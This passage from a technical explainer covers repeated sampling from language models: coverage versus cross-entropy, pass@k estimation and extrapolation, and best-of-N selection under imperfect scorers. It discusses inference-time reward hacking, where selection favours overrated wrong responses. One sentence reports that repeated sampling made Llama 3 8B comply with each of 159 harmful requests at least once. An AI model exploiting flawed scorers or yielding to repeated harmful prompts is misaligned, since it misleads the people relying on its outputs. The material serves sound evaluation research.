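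A rule based on the KL divergence alone cannot be much better, because some pairs of distributions come close to the bound. Chen and colleagues construct one such pair by giving a response N times as much probability under the target as under the base model and spreading the rest evenly, similar to the case of the neglected response. At N = 1,000, the bound for that case is 0.0002 and the true value is 0.0001. Targets with the same divergence can therefore require very different amounts of sampling, depending on whether they differ from the base model slightly everywhere or drastically in a few places.

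### How pre-training creates coverage

A base model gets most of its coverage from pre-training, where it learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. The usual measure of progress is cross-entropy, the average of −log P(text) under the model. Cross-entropy equals the KL divergence of the data from the model plus a constant, the unpredictability of the data. Lowering cross-entropy therefore lowers the KL divergence, but it doesn't necessarily improve coverage.

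Chen and colleagues take the distribution of the training data as the target and ask how well the trained model covers it. Coverage of the data carries over to a task if the data contain enough good responses. Suppose 10% of the data's responses to a kind of prompt are correct. Conditioning on correctness multiplies every ratio by ten, so if Cov_(N/10) is ε for the data, the shortfall on the task is about 10ε. If the data contain almost no correct responses, we have little reason to expect the model to cover them.

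Chen and colleagues prove that coverage can be good even when the KL divergence is large or infinite. This matters for long texts because the divergence adds up over tokens. A discrepancy of 0.01 per token becomes 10 over 1,000 tokens, and exp(KL) grows exponentially with length, which would suggest very poor coverage. Chen and colleagues also prove that, even for a simple class of models, the divergence after training on n examples can be at least H/(4n), where H is the length of the text.

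Suppose a model has a single yes/no output, "yes" has a true probability of 1 in 10,000, and the model trains on 1,000 examples. There is a 90% chance that "yes" never appears, in which case the best fit to the data gives it probability zero and the KL divergence is infinite. But Cov_N is only 1 in 10,000 for every N above 1, because "yes" is the only output whose probability the model underestimates. An output common enough to matter, say one in ten, would appear about 100 times, and the model would almost certainly estimate its probability to within a factor of two.

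The general theorem rests on a similar idea. If a model gives a training example N times less probability than the true distribution does, that example lowers the model's total log-probability by log N. A model with many such examples would fit the data worse than the true distribution, so it could not be the best fit. The larger N is, the fewer such examples the best fit can have. The resulting bound on Cov_N has two parts. For a given complexity of the model class, the first shrinks in proportion to 1/(n log N). The second accounts for responses too rare to show up in the data. Neither contains the explicit factor for length that appears in bounds on the KL divergence. Chen and colleagues use the term "coverage principle" for the finding that next-token training can improve coverage faster than it improves cross-entropy.

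The theorem assumes that some model in the class matches the data distribution exactly and that training finds the best fit. Real training takes many small steps and may not meet either assumption. For simplified linear models, Chen and colleagues found that plain gradient descent with one pass over the data can leave a neglected share that grows with the length of the text. Rescaling each step by the size of the gradient removes this dependence. They speculate that the popular optimiser Adam may have a similar benefit because it also rescales its steps.

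### When cross-entropy improves and coverage worsens

Chen and colleagues compared the two measures in small transformers that learned to find paths through graphs. Each prompt listed a graph's connections, a starting node and a destination. Eight layers of four nodes each separated the start from the destination. Six layers had one node that led onward and the other two had two, so each graph had four valid paths. The training data showed only one of the four, chosen by a hidden rule.

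In 90% of the graphs, wherever there was a choice of nodes, the correct path went through the even-numbered node in even-numbered layers and the odd-numbered node in odd-numbered layers. In the other 10% it did the opposite. The prompt contained enough information to work out which rule applied, but this took a calculation over half of the graph's nodes, which was too hard for the model to learn. A model that could not tell the two kinds of graph apart could still give both rules some probability, so that repeated sampling would find the correct path.

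The researchers first trained a model on a broader mixture of graphs and then fine-tuned it on this one, recording its performance along the way. The KL divergence fell throughout fine-tuning, but coverage improved at first and then worsened, so the best checkpoint for repeated sampling came partway through. Coverage worsened as the model fitted the common kind of graph more closely and the rare kind less closely.

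They then compared both measures with pass@N, the share of problems for which at least one of N sampled responses is correct. For small N, the KL divergence and the coverage profile predicted pass@N about equally well, but for large N, coverage predicted it better. This makes sense because a model that almost never follows the rule on a tenth of the graphs scores only slightly lower on a first attempt, but keeps failing on those graphs even after many attempts.

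A second experiment varied the length of the paths, with 8, 16 or 24 layers between start and destination. In 94% of the graphs only one path was valid, and the model learned these quickly. Another 5% followed a rule too difficult for it to learn, and in the remaining 1% the path in the data was chosen at random from 16 valid ones. At the end of training, the KL divergence was proportional to path length, while Cov_N did not vary with it. Each additional layer in the difficult graphs gave the model more ways to be wrong, which increased the divergence, but these graphs made up 5% of the total at every path length.

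Chen and colleagues designed both tasks to bring out these effects, so the results do not show how often coverage and cross-entropy diverge in large language models. They do, however, show that the checkpoint with the lowest cross-entropy can be the wrong one to sample from. Chen and colleagues also cite earlier experiments by other researchers in which pass@N declined as training continued.

### What developers can estimate

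Measuring the KL divergence or the coverage profile directly requires the probability that the target distribution gives to each response. These probabilities are generally unknown when the target is the distribution behind a set of texts, because the texts are only samples from it. Distillation, in which a model learns to imitate another model, is an exception because the teacher's probabilities are available. Without these probabilities, cross-entropy is still easy to estimate and is an upper bound on the KL divergence, but the gap between them is unknown.

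Developers can still compare candidate models. Chen and colleagues propose a tournament on texts kept out of training. Each pair of candidates is compared by counting how often one gives a text at least N times as much probability as the other. The winner is the candidate whose worst result against any rival is best. In the graph experiment, the tournament chose checkpoints with a higher pass@N than those with the lowest KL divergence.

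A verifier makes the distance much easier to measure. If the target is the base model conditioned on success, all four measures follow from p, the base model's probability of success. A developer can estimate p for each prompt by sampling responses and calculating the fraction that the verifier accepts.

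## What repeated sampling finds in practice

Within a benchmark, p can be close to one on some problems and below one in a million on others. Researchers therefore usually report pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k draws, 1 − (1 − p)^k, averaged over all the problems.

### Estimating pass@k

Suppose a researcher draws 20 responses to a problem, finds one correct, and wants to estimate pass@10. Putting the observed rate of 1/20 into the formula gives 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. Estimates made this way are too low on average, because overestimating the rate raises the result by less than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it.

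The standard estimator is the share of all possible sets of k responses, out of the n drawn, that contain a correct one. If c of the n responses are correct, this is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With one correct response among 20, half of all sets of ten contain it, so the estimate is 50%. The estimator is unbiased because any k of the n responses are themselves k independent draws, which all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. It works only when k is no larger than n.

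### Large Language Monkeys

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, applied this estimator to far more samples than most evaluations use. They drew 10,000 responses per problem on mathematics and programming benchmarks, and 250 on SWE-bench Lite, where a model fixes bugs in real software.

| Model | Benchmark | pass@1 | pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 56% (k = 250) |
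| Gemma-2B | CodeContests (programming) | 0.02% | 7.1% (k = 10,000) |
| Pythia-160M | MATH (word problems) | 0.27% | 57% (k = 10,000) |
| Pythia, all eight sizes | CodeContests | 0% | 0% (k = 10,000) |

At the time, the best system solved 43% of SWE-bench Lite in one attempt. Repeated sampling was sometimes also cheaper. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model cost $10.80 in total and solved 29.6% of the issues, while one attempt per issue with GPT-4o cost $39 and solved 24%.

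On programming tasks, a developer can get these gains by running tests. On MATH, Brown and colleagues compared final answers with an answer key, which a user with a new problem would not have. Some of Pythia-160M's 57% may also be lucky guesses, since many MATH answers are small whole numbers. A program that passes a set of tests is much harder to guess, which may partly explain why Pythia scored zero on CodeContests. Brown and colleagues suggest another reason, that its training data contained less code.

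In repeated-sampling experiments, −log(pass@k) was roughly proportional to a negative power of k for most models and tasks. When pass@k is close to one, −log(pass@k) almost equals the share of problems left unsolved, so that share also falls roughly as a power of k.

### Why the average falls so slowly

This pattern is puzzling because the failure rate on any one problem, (1 − p)^k, falls exponentially. If ten samples halve the chance that a problem remains unsolved, 100 samples divide it by 1,024. Under a power law, every tenfold increase in k divides the unsolved share by the same number. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found that the failure rate on each of 128 MATH problems fell exponentially, while the average across those problems followed a power law.

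The way p varies across problems explains this. After k samples, the model has probably solved the problems with p well above 1/k but not those with p well below it. The unsolved share is therefore roughly the share of problems with p below 1/k, and how it declines as k grows depends on how many problems have a very small p.

Let f(p) be the density of p across problems. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the unsolved share approaches A × k^(−b) for large k exactly when

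f(p) approaches [A/Γ(b)] × p^(b−1) as p goes to zero.

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. One direction takes only a few lines. The unsolved share is the integral of (1 − p)^k × f(p), and for small p the first factor is close to e^(−pk). Setting f(p) = C × p^(b−1) and substituting z = pk turns the integral into

C × k^(−b) × ∫ z^(b−1) e^(−z) dz = C × Γ(b) × k^(−b).

A smaller b means that more problems are crowded near p = 0, so the unsolved share falls more slowly.

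If p has density a × p^(a−1) across the problems in a benchmark, with a = 0.3, then the average p is 23%, but a quarter of the problems have p below 1%. The table compares the unsolved share on this benchmark with the share on two others: one where every problem has p = 23%, and one where p is zero for a fifth of the problems and follows the same density for the rest.

| Samples per problem | Every p = 23% | Density with a = 0.3 | Same density, but a fifth have p = 0 |
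|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 77% | 82% |
| 10 | 7% | 44% | 55% |
| 100 | almost 0 | 22.5% | 38% |
| 1,000 | almost 0 | 11.3% | 29% |
| 10,000 | almost 0 | 5.7% | 24.5% |

With a = 0.3, halving the unsolved share takes about ten times as many samples (2^(1/0.3)). In the last column, the unsolved share approaches 20% but never falls below it, however many samples are drawn.

A benchmark without very small values of p departs from the power law in the other direction. Schaeffer and colleagues examined repeated attempts to make models comply with 159 harmful requests. Llama 3 8B complied with every request at least once within the sampling budget, and its rate of successful refusal fell faster than any power law.

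### Measurements on newer models

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) reports 32 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 on each of 290 of these problems.

| Runs | Problems solved at least once | Share of the remaining problems solved by the latest doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 (29%) | |
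| 2 | 101 (35%) | 7.8% |
| 4 | 114 (39%) | 6.9% |
| 8 | 123 (43%) | 5.1% |
| 16 | 130 (45%) | 4.2% |
| 32 | 134 (46%) | 2.5% |

Under a power law, the last column would settle at a constant (19% in the example with a = 0.3). For GPT-5 it kept shrinking, as it would if p were zero or extremely small for many of the problems. Epoch AI guessed that GPT-5 would level off below 50%, but could not rule out very slow growth without a limit.

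As a check, the researcher chose ten problems that no run had solved and sampled each another 100 times, without success. By the rule of three, 132 failures on one problem are still consistent with a p of up to 2.3%. Epoch AI gives the example of a ten-step problem where the model gets each step right half the time. Its p is about one in 1,000, and it takes 709 samples to have an even chance of solving it.

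A better model can pass such a ceiling in a single attempt. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on the same tiers of the benchmark, more than GPT-5 had solved in 32 runs. Ten runs of GPT-5.4 together solved 38% of the 48 problems in the hardest tier, the same share as GPT-5.4 Pro solved on its own.

A rare success can still be a good sign of what the next model will do. When Epoch AI tested GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath's hardest tier, earlier models had solved 13 of the problems at least once. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of those 13 but only four of the other 35.

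Another method may also make better use of the computation that repeated runs require. *PANINI-DR* (2026) compares its own research system with repeated runs of another agent, SLEUTH, on 150 questions. A single SLEUTH run answered 61.3% of the questions correctly. At least one run was correct on 66.0% of the questions with two runs and 70.0% with eight. The paper's system answered 73.3% correctly with slightly less computation than the eight runs, so even choosing the best of the eight every time would not have matched it.

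### Extrapolating from a few samples

Drawing 10,000 responses per problem takes a lot of compute, so researchers often draw a few and extrapolate. But the smallest values of p are hard to estimate from a few samples. For a problem with p = 1/1,000, 16 samples all fail 98.4% of the time, and for one with p = 1/1,000,000, they almost always do. With 1,000 samples, the chance that all fail is 37% for the first problem and 99.9% for the second.

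Testing more problems does not remove this uncertainty if each problem is sampled only once. Suppose half of the samples are correct. Every problem might have p = 0.5, so that further sampling would solve them all. But the same result could occur if half the problems have p = 1 and the rest have p = 0, and further sampling would then solve no more of them.

Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, proved in general that the counts of successes from n samples per problem determine the averages of p, p², and so on up to pⁿ, where p is the probability of success on a problem. These averages fix pass@k for every k up to n. They also proved that for larger k, except in special cases, different distributions of p can produce the same counts but different values of pass@k.

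They then calculated how much this matters for the data from *Large Language Monkeys*. They assumed a researcher had 16 samples per problem and unlimited problems of the same kinds, and found every share of problems that could remain unsolved at k = 1,000 given the counts.

| Model and benchmark | Possible unsolved share at k = 1,000, from 16 samples | Share calculated from 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
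| Llama-3-8B, MATH | 0.09% to 16.8% | 6.7% |
| Llama-3-70B, MATH | 0.003% to 7.6% | 3.1% |
| Llama-3-70B, GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.21% to 0.48% | 0.21% |
| Llama-3-70B, CodeContests | 50% to 78% | 71% |

With 64 samples per problem, the range for Llama-3-70B on MATH narrows to 3.1–3.2%. A real benchmark of about a hundred problems adds sampling error. Even 10,000 samples leave the far end of the curve somewhat uncertain, because Llama-3-70B never solved 87 of the 140 CodeContests problems, and p for each of those 87 could be anywhere from zero to 0.03%.

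Any forecast beyond n therefore rests on an assumption about the shape of the distribution. The most common method fits a straight line to log(−log(pass@k)) against log k. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) points out several faults in this method. The points used to fit the line all come from the same samples, so they are not independent, and some are much noisier than others. The slope at small k may also differ from the slope at large k. Some of the fitted lines predicted pass rates above 100%.

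Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a distribution to the values of p. They used the share of problems with no successes to estimate how many have a p too small to measure. On artificial data with a known exponent, this reduced the error in the estimated exponent about tenfold. Kazdan and colleagues found that the method tends to overestimate the number of very hard problems because it sorts the observed rates into bins of unequal width. They instead fitted a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, directly to the counts of successes and failures.

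They also allocate samples differently, giving each new attempt to the problem with the fewest successes so far and breaking ties in favour of the problem with the fewest attempts. This favours hard problems, because knowing whether an easy problem has p = 0.25 or p = 0.75 barely helps predict pass@1,000. In tests on three benchmarks, their forecasts were closer to the measured values than those of earlier methods. The tests could not assess accuracy for p below about one in 10,000, because the data had only 10,000 samples per problem.

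A beta distribution can still have the wrong shape. When Singh and Singh fitted one to 64 samples per problem on GSM8K, it predicted an unsolved share of 0.001% at k = 1,000, about 200 times too low. The entire unsolved share came from one problem, which Llama-3-70B solved 13 times in 10,000 attempts. Every other problem had p above 20%, so a smooth curve fitted mostly to easy problems gave almost no weight to the outlier. On MATH, the same method predicted too high an unsolved share, by 33% for the smaller model and 43% for the larger. Sampling the hard problems more would help reveal such an outlier, but the fitted curve might still be unable to represent it.

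### Spending a fixed budget across problems

A developer with many problems and a limited budget also has to decide which problem to attempt next. The simplest policy is to sample one problem until the model solves it and then move to the next. With the density in the example above, half the problems have p above 10%, but the average number of attempts needed to solve a problem is infinite because the average of 1/p is infinite. The developer eventually reaches a problem that uses up the rest of the budget.

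Meir and colleagues propose a method called Reset-and-Discard. The model gets one attempt at each problem, the developer removes the problems it solves, and the rest go to the back of the queue for another round. This order helps because an attempt is more likely to succeed on an untried problem than on one the model has already failed. In the example, a first attempt succeeds 23% of the time on average, but the next attempt succeeds only 2.7% of the time after ten failures on a problem and 0.3% after 100.

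Meir and colleagues proved that when the developer does not know in advance which problems are hard, the best policy of this kind is to move on after every attempt, as Reset-and-Discard does. This holds for any distribution of p. If the power-law exponent is below one and each problem is sampled until it is solved, the number of problems solved grows more slowly than the budget. With Reset-and-Discard, the number grows in proportion to the budget until fresh problems run out. The advantage persists with an imperfect verifier as long as its false acceptance and false rejection rates add up to less than one.

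On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B solved 81% of the problems in the first round, while the same number of attempts spent on one problem at a time solved 34%. On SWE-bench Lite, sampling in rounds reached the same coverage with 17 to 36 times fewer attempts. It also takes fewer attempts to estimate the exponent this way. The number of unsolved problems divided by the number solved in the next round rises linearly with the number of rounds, with a slope of one over the exponent. Fifteen rounds on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, gave an exponent of 0.34, which matched the value from 100 attempts at every problem.

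The saving comes from postponing hard problems. A developer who needs one particular proof still has to make 1/p draws on average.

### When a high pass@k misleads

If a question has 30 possible answers, a model that picks one at random each time has a 97% chance of giving the right answer at least once in 100 attempts. *BEYOND PASS@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) describes a real case, a set of probability problems whose test answers took only 30 different values. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached a pass@k of 100% on these problems at 8,192 samples. FrontierMath mostly avoids this problem because its answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions.

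Dragoi and colleagues propose reporting Cover@τ, the share of problems for which p is at least τ. The random guesser has p = 1/30 on every problem, so its Cover@0.2 is zero. They also show how the two measures are related:

pass@k = ∫ Cover@τ × k(1 − τ)^(k−1) dτ, for τ from 0 to 1.

The weights add up to one, so pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ. For k = 1, all thresholds count equally. For k = 1,000, 95% of the weight falls on thresholds below 0.003, so pass@1,000 almost entirely measures how many problems have a p above roughly one in 1,000.

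The choice of threshold can change which model looks best. Dragoi and colleagues trained the Qwen model with several reinforcement learning methods and tested each version on integration problems. The version trained with GRPO had the highest pass@1, at 59.7%, and the highest Cover@0.2. But at τ = 0.8, it covered 48.7% of the problems, while the version trained with KL-Cov covered 56.3%. The choice of measure also affects comparisons of models before and after reinforcement learning, where base models often catch up at large k.

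A low p matters less when the verifier checks the whole response, because a proof that appears once in 10,000 draws is as valid as one that appears every time. A developer who can draw N responses per problem may reasonably set τ at 3/N, which gives each covered problem at least a 95% chance of success. A higher threshold makes sense when a guess could pass the check, or when users will see a single unchecked response.

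### Success rates in large proof searches

AI systems solved several famous mathematical problems in 2026, but the published accounts rarely give enough information to estimate p. Nobody knows how many problems the systems attempted because, as the mathematician Terence Tao complained in a lecture cited by Epoch AI, "successes are announced and failures are not".

The largest searches also did not consist of independent draws. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once, and that work on the problem used about 130 billion tokens. The agents exchanged messages, OpenAI passed useful findings between groups, and a further-trained model replaced the original partway through. Dividing one proof by 10,000 agents would therefore not give a success rate per attempt.

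Anthropic describes a similar change of method in its work on the Riemann hypothesis. A research version of Claude tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. It then spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, and this second session produced a new lower bound. The 650 failures are weak evidence about the chance of success in the second session, because it used a different procedure.

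OpenAI (2026) measured how often its models solved the unit distance problem, a question about distances between points in the plane, with varying amounts of computation. It did so after verifying a first proof, so the results are for a problem its models were already known to be able to solve. That proof came from a test on a collection of problems posed by Paul Erdős, and OpenAI does not report how many problems the test included or what share were solved.

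Controlled tests give lower figures than the announcements might suggest. In one, Epoch AI gave five AI systems a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the other four scored zero. These are rates per $300 budget, which may cover many attempts.

In *Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem*, Naskręcki reports that a language model correctly answered a research-level problem in arithmetic geometry in one of 11 independent attempts. The problem requires seven steps, and its answer is a large integer. With so few attempts, the 95% confidence interval for p, the success rate per attempt, runs from 0.2% to 41%. Together, the attempts covered most of the solution, but the model could not combine what it found in different attempts because they were sampled independently.

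## Why more samples can hurt when the scorer is imperfect

Suppose the developer who wants a proof of the lemma has a scorer instead of a proof checker. The scorer passes every valid proof and one in 1,000 invalid ones. The base model still produces a valid proof once in 10,000 draws. A million draws contain about 100 valid proofs, which all pass, and 999,900 invalid ones, of which about 1,000 pass. Only about 9% of the responses that pass are valid. Ten million draws yield ten times as many passing responses, both valid and invalid, so the share stays at about 9%.

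### A ceiling set by false acceptances

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for a developer who draws N responses and submits a random one of those that pass. Let a be the chance that a draw is good and passes, and s the chance that it passes at all. Then

P(success) = (a/s) × [1 − (1 − s)^N].

N does not affect the first factor, which is the share of passing responses that are good. Increasing N raises only the second, the chance that at least one response passes, which approaches one as N grows.

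| Draws | Success with a perfect verifier | Success with one false pass in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 6.1% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 9.1% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 9.1% |

With few draws, the imperfect scorer does almost as well as the perfect one because usually nothing passes. Its errors matter only once the developer draws enough responses to have a real chance of finding a valid proof. For half of the passing responses to be valid, the scorer can wrongly pass only one in 10,000 invalid proofs, and for 99% to be valid, about one in a million. By the rule of three, showing that a scorer meets the one-in-a-million limit requires testing it on about 3 million invalid proofs without a single false pass.

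Many automatic checks are much less reliable. For the HumanEval programming problems, Iyengar compared the original tests with a stricter set. The original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. Across 17 models, this false-pass rate rose closely with ability, a pattern Stroebl and colleagues had reported in 2024. A rate measured on one model may therefore be far too low for a better one.

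If two scorers each wrongly pass one bad response in 1,000 and their errors are independent, requiring both to pass a response would reduce false passes to one in a million. But scorers tend to make the same mistakes. Iyengar examined 11,015 wrong answers to MATH problems that eight language models had judged, and found that a third of the answers were each accepted by at least six of the models. Taking a majority of nine judgements rather than one raised the acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but also that of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. With many samples, extra judgements improve the result only if they raise the acceptance of good responses by a larger factor than that of bad ones. They did so on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where nine judgements added 4.8 percentage points to the success rate with 64 samples.

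### When the top score goes to a bad response

An imperfect pass/fail scorer limits how high the success rate can go, but an imperfect graded scorer can make it fall as more samples are drawn. Iyengar shows that as N grows, the success rate of best-of-N approaches the share of top-scoring responses that are good. If that share is smaller than the share among responses with slightly lower scores, drawing more samples eventually reduces the success rate.

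Consider a base model with three kinds of response:

| Kind of response | Share of draws | Score | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bad | 89.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 10% | 0.9 | 1 |
| Overrated bad | 0.1% | 1 | 0 |

The reward model overrates 0.1% of draws and slightly underrates good responses, but is otherwise accurate. Best-of-N returns a good response if the draws include at least one good response and no overrated one. The probability of this is 0.999^N − 0.899^N.

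| N | 1 | 10 | 44 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a good response | 10% | 65% | 95% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |

The average score of the chosen response rises throughout this table. Researchers call the pattern over-optimisation or reward hacking. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines it by a threshold beyond which the true reward is lower, even though the score and the KL divergence from the base model keep rising.

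Real models show the same rise and fall. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, ran best-of-N on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with OASST, a small open reward model. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at N = 512. On BigBench-Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. In their explanation, a large N selects responses unlike those the reward model learned from, and the scores of these responses reflect features such as formatting more than correctness.

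A developer cannot find the peak by watching the score. On GSM8K, Schweisthal and colleagues found that the OASST score kept rising after accuracy peaked, for all three base models they tested. They propose estimating how well each N would do from a log of single responses with their true rewards. Their cautious rule picks the N with the highest lower confidence bound on the improvement over one draw, and stays with one draw if no bound is positive. The estimates become less precise as N grows, because the log rarely contains the kind of response a large N selects.

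Over-optimisation also depends on the task. Iyengar reports that choosing the response with the highest score from Weaver, a system that combines many weak verifiers, gave 86% to 93% accuracy on MATH problems, compared with about 81% for selection by judges. On GPQA, the same rule gave about 43%, less than filtering the responses with a single judgement.

### How much a given error can cost

Huang and colleagues ask how well any selection method can do with an imperfect reward model. In their "sample-and-evaluate" framework, an algorithm receives N responses from the base model, along with each response's reward-model score and its probability under the base model. The framework uses N to measure how much computation the algorithm needs. The algorithm cannot see the true reward. Its regret is the average true reward of a chosen target policy minus its own average true reward.

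Two quantities determine the results. One is the average coverage ratio C between the target policy and the base model. The other is the reward model's average squared error on responses from the base model:

ε² = average of (score − true reward)².

For any algorithm and any C of at least 16, Huang and colleagues prove that there is a problem on which the loss is at least

¼ × √(C × ε²).

This limit does not depend on the number of draws. To see where the square root comes from, suppose a set of responses has total probability 1/C under the base model, and a target policy chooses only from this set. If the reward model is wrong by √C × ε on every response in the set and exact on all others, its average squared error under the base model is (1/C) × C × ε², or ε². So an error that is small on average under the base model can be √C times larger on the responses the target policy chooses. More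 draws cannot reveal this error, because they add reward model scores without adding true rewards to compare them with.

In the lemma, C is 10,000, and a scorer with one false pass in 1,000 has a squared error of about 0.001. The square root of their product is about 3.2. The reward cannot exceed one, so a guarantee of this size is useless. Reducing the square root to 0.1 requires a squared error of one in a million, the same accuracy needed for 99% valid proofs in the base-rate calculation.

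For best-of-N, with rewards between 0 and 1, Huang and colleagues prove that the loss is at most a constant times

C × log(1/ε) / N + √(N × ε²),

provided N is somewhat larger than C. The first term is the risk of not drawing a response as good as the target's, and it falls as N grows. The second is the risk of choosing a response because of an error in its score. Because of the N-fold ceiling, best-of-N can raise the average squared error to at most N × ε². The average error is at most the square root of that.

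The next table leaves out the constant and the logarithm, and takes C = 100 and ε = 0.001.

| N | Not finding a good response (C/N) | Trusting a wrong score (√(N × ε²)) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.100 | 0.032 | 0.13 |
| 3,400 | 0.029 | 0.058 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.100 | 0.11 |
| 100,000 | 0.001 | 0.316 | 0.32 |

The best N grows in proportion to (C/ε)^(2/3), and the loss at that N grows in proportion to (C × ε²)^(1/3). In this example the best sum is about 0.09, while √(C × ε²) is only 0.01. The gap reflects a real limit of best-of-N rather than a weakness of the proof. Huang and colleagues show that for every N there is a problem with a modest C on which best-of-N loses at least about ε^(2/3). At ε = 0.001 that loss is 0.01, while the general limit would be nearer 0.001.

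Best-of-N does better if the worst-case ratio, C_max, is bounded. The first term then becomes e^(−N/C_max), which falls much faster than C/N. With C_max = 100, about 700 draws reduce the sum to 0.03, a third of the previous loss with a fifth of the draws. The bound helps because it rules out responses with enormous ratios, which best-of-N takes a great many samples to reach. An average ratio of 100 still allows a few of the target's responses to have such ratios.

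When rewards are pass/fail and the target is the base model conditioned on success, the two ratios are equal, so best-of-N with the right N is close to the best that any algorithm can guarantee. But the right N depends on C and ε, which change from prompt to prompt and are seldom known to the developer.

### Selecting with a limit on trust

In best-of-N, one number controls both how widely the developer searches and how far the selection trusts the score. Huang and colleagues separate the two in an algorithm called InferenceTimePessimism. It aims at the distribution

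target(y) = base(y) × max{(score(y) − λ)/β, 0},

where the developer chooses β and the constant λ makes the probabilities sum to one. This distribution maximises the average score minus β times the chi-squared divergence from the base model. The divergence here is half of C − 1, so the method penalises exactly the ratio that appears in the lower bound. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Draw N responses from the base model and score them.
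2. Estimate λ by finding the value at which max{(score − λ)/β, 0} averages one over these responses. Sorting the scores makes this quick.
3. Go through a batch of N draws and accept each with probability equal to its weight, max{(score − λ)/β, 0}, divided by the largest weight any score could have. Return the first accepted response.
4. If no response is accepted, return one further draw from the base model.

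In the example with three kinds of response and β = 0.05, λ is about 0.41. Ordinary bad responses have weight zero, good ones 9.9 and overrated ones 11.9. The algorithm therefore accepts every overrated response it draws and 83% of the good ones. But good responses are 100 times as common as overrated ones, so 98.8% of the responses it returns are good. After estimating λ, it needs about 12 draws on average to accept a response.

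A larger N does no harm because it only makes the estimate of λ more precise and makes the algorithm less likely to reject every response. Whether N is 1,000 or a million, the overrated responses are at most 11.9 times as probable as under the base model, whereas best-of-N can make them almost N times as probable. The choice of β still matters. At β = 0.001 the overrated responses make up 11% of the output, and at β = 0.5 the algorithm stays so close to the base model that only 26% of its responses are good.

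The chi-squared penalty also keeps the number of draws manageable. With scores between 0 and 1 and β = 0.05, no weight can exceed 21. The tilted distribution from the KL-regularised objective uses exp(score/β) instead, which can multiply a response's probability by up to e²⁰, or about 485 million. Rejection sampling then needs about that many draws.

Huang and colleagues prove that, with enough draws, the loss is at most a constant times

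√(C × ε²) + β × C + ε²/β.

The second term is the loss from caution, and the third is the loss from trusting the scores. Setting β = ε/√C makes all three terms equal, so the loss matches the general lower bound up to a constant factor. With C = 100 and ε = 0.001, this takes on the order of 10,000 draws and gives a loss on the order of 0.01. The guarantee does not weaken as N grows, a property that Huang and colleagues call scaling-monotonicity. Actual performance can still decline if it starts above the guaranteed level, but it cannot fall below that level. The ideal β depends on C and ε, just as the ideal N does for best-of-N.

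Huang and colleagues generated about 20,000 responses to each question in GSM8K, the college mathematics and chemistry parts of MMLU, and a sample of MATH. They used several base models and four reward models, the latter ranging in size from OASST, with 1.4 billion parameters, to the much larger ARMO-RM. The table gives the change in accuracy relative to a single draw from Mistral-7B, with N = 8,192 for best-of-N.

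| Task | OASST, best-of-N | OASST, pessimism | ARMO-RM, best-of-N | ARMO-RM, pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −12.1% | +4.2% | +63.7% | +53.2% |
| MMLU | −1.7% | +1.3% | +22.2% | +24.6% |
| MATH | −20.1% | +10.3% | +102.1% | +91.4% |

With the weak reward model, best-of-N made GSM8K and MATH answers worse than a single draw, while pessimism improved them somewhat. With the strong reward model, best-of-N did better on both. The differences on MMLU are within the margin of error. The comparison gives pessimism an advantage, because Huang and colleagues report its best β but did not tune N for best-of-N. With a well-chosen N, they found the two methods similar, which they attribute to the pass/fail rewards. A trial on open-ended chat questions, where rewards are graded, was too small to show which method was better.

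Caution in selecting answers may be unnecessary when the reward model is strong. On one GSM8K question that Huang and colleagues plotted, the strong reward model, ARMO-RM, gave its highest scores only to correct answers, so drawing more samples could not lead to a wrong answer being selected. In these experiments, choosing a better reward model made far more difference than choosing a better selection rule.

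Yu and colleagues consider the chi-squared method too conservative, because it restrains departures towards better answers as much as any other departure from the base model. They instead train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses from the base model. The network predicts poorly on unusual responses, so they subtract a multiple of its error from each response's score. At N = 512 this raised accuracy from 71.5% to 81.1% on GSM8K and from 1.7% to 11.0% on BigBench-Hard. Ignoring the reward model's score and choosing the response with the smallest prediction error raised BigBench-Hard accuracy further, to 22.1%, so using the score lowered accuracy on that benchmark.

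### Measuring success by win rate

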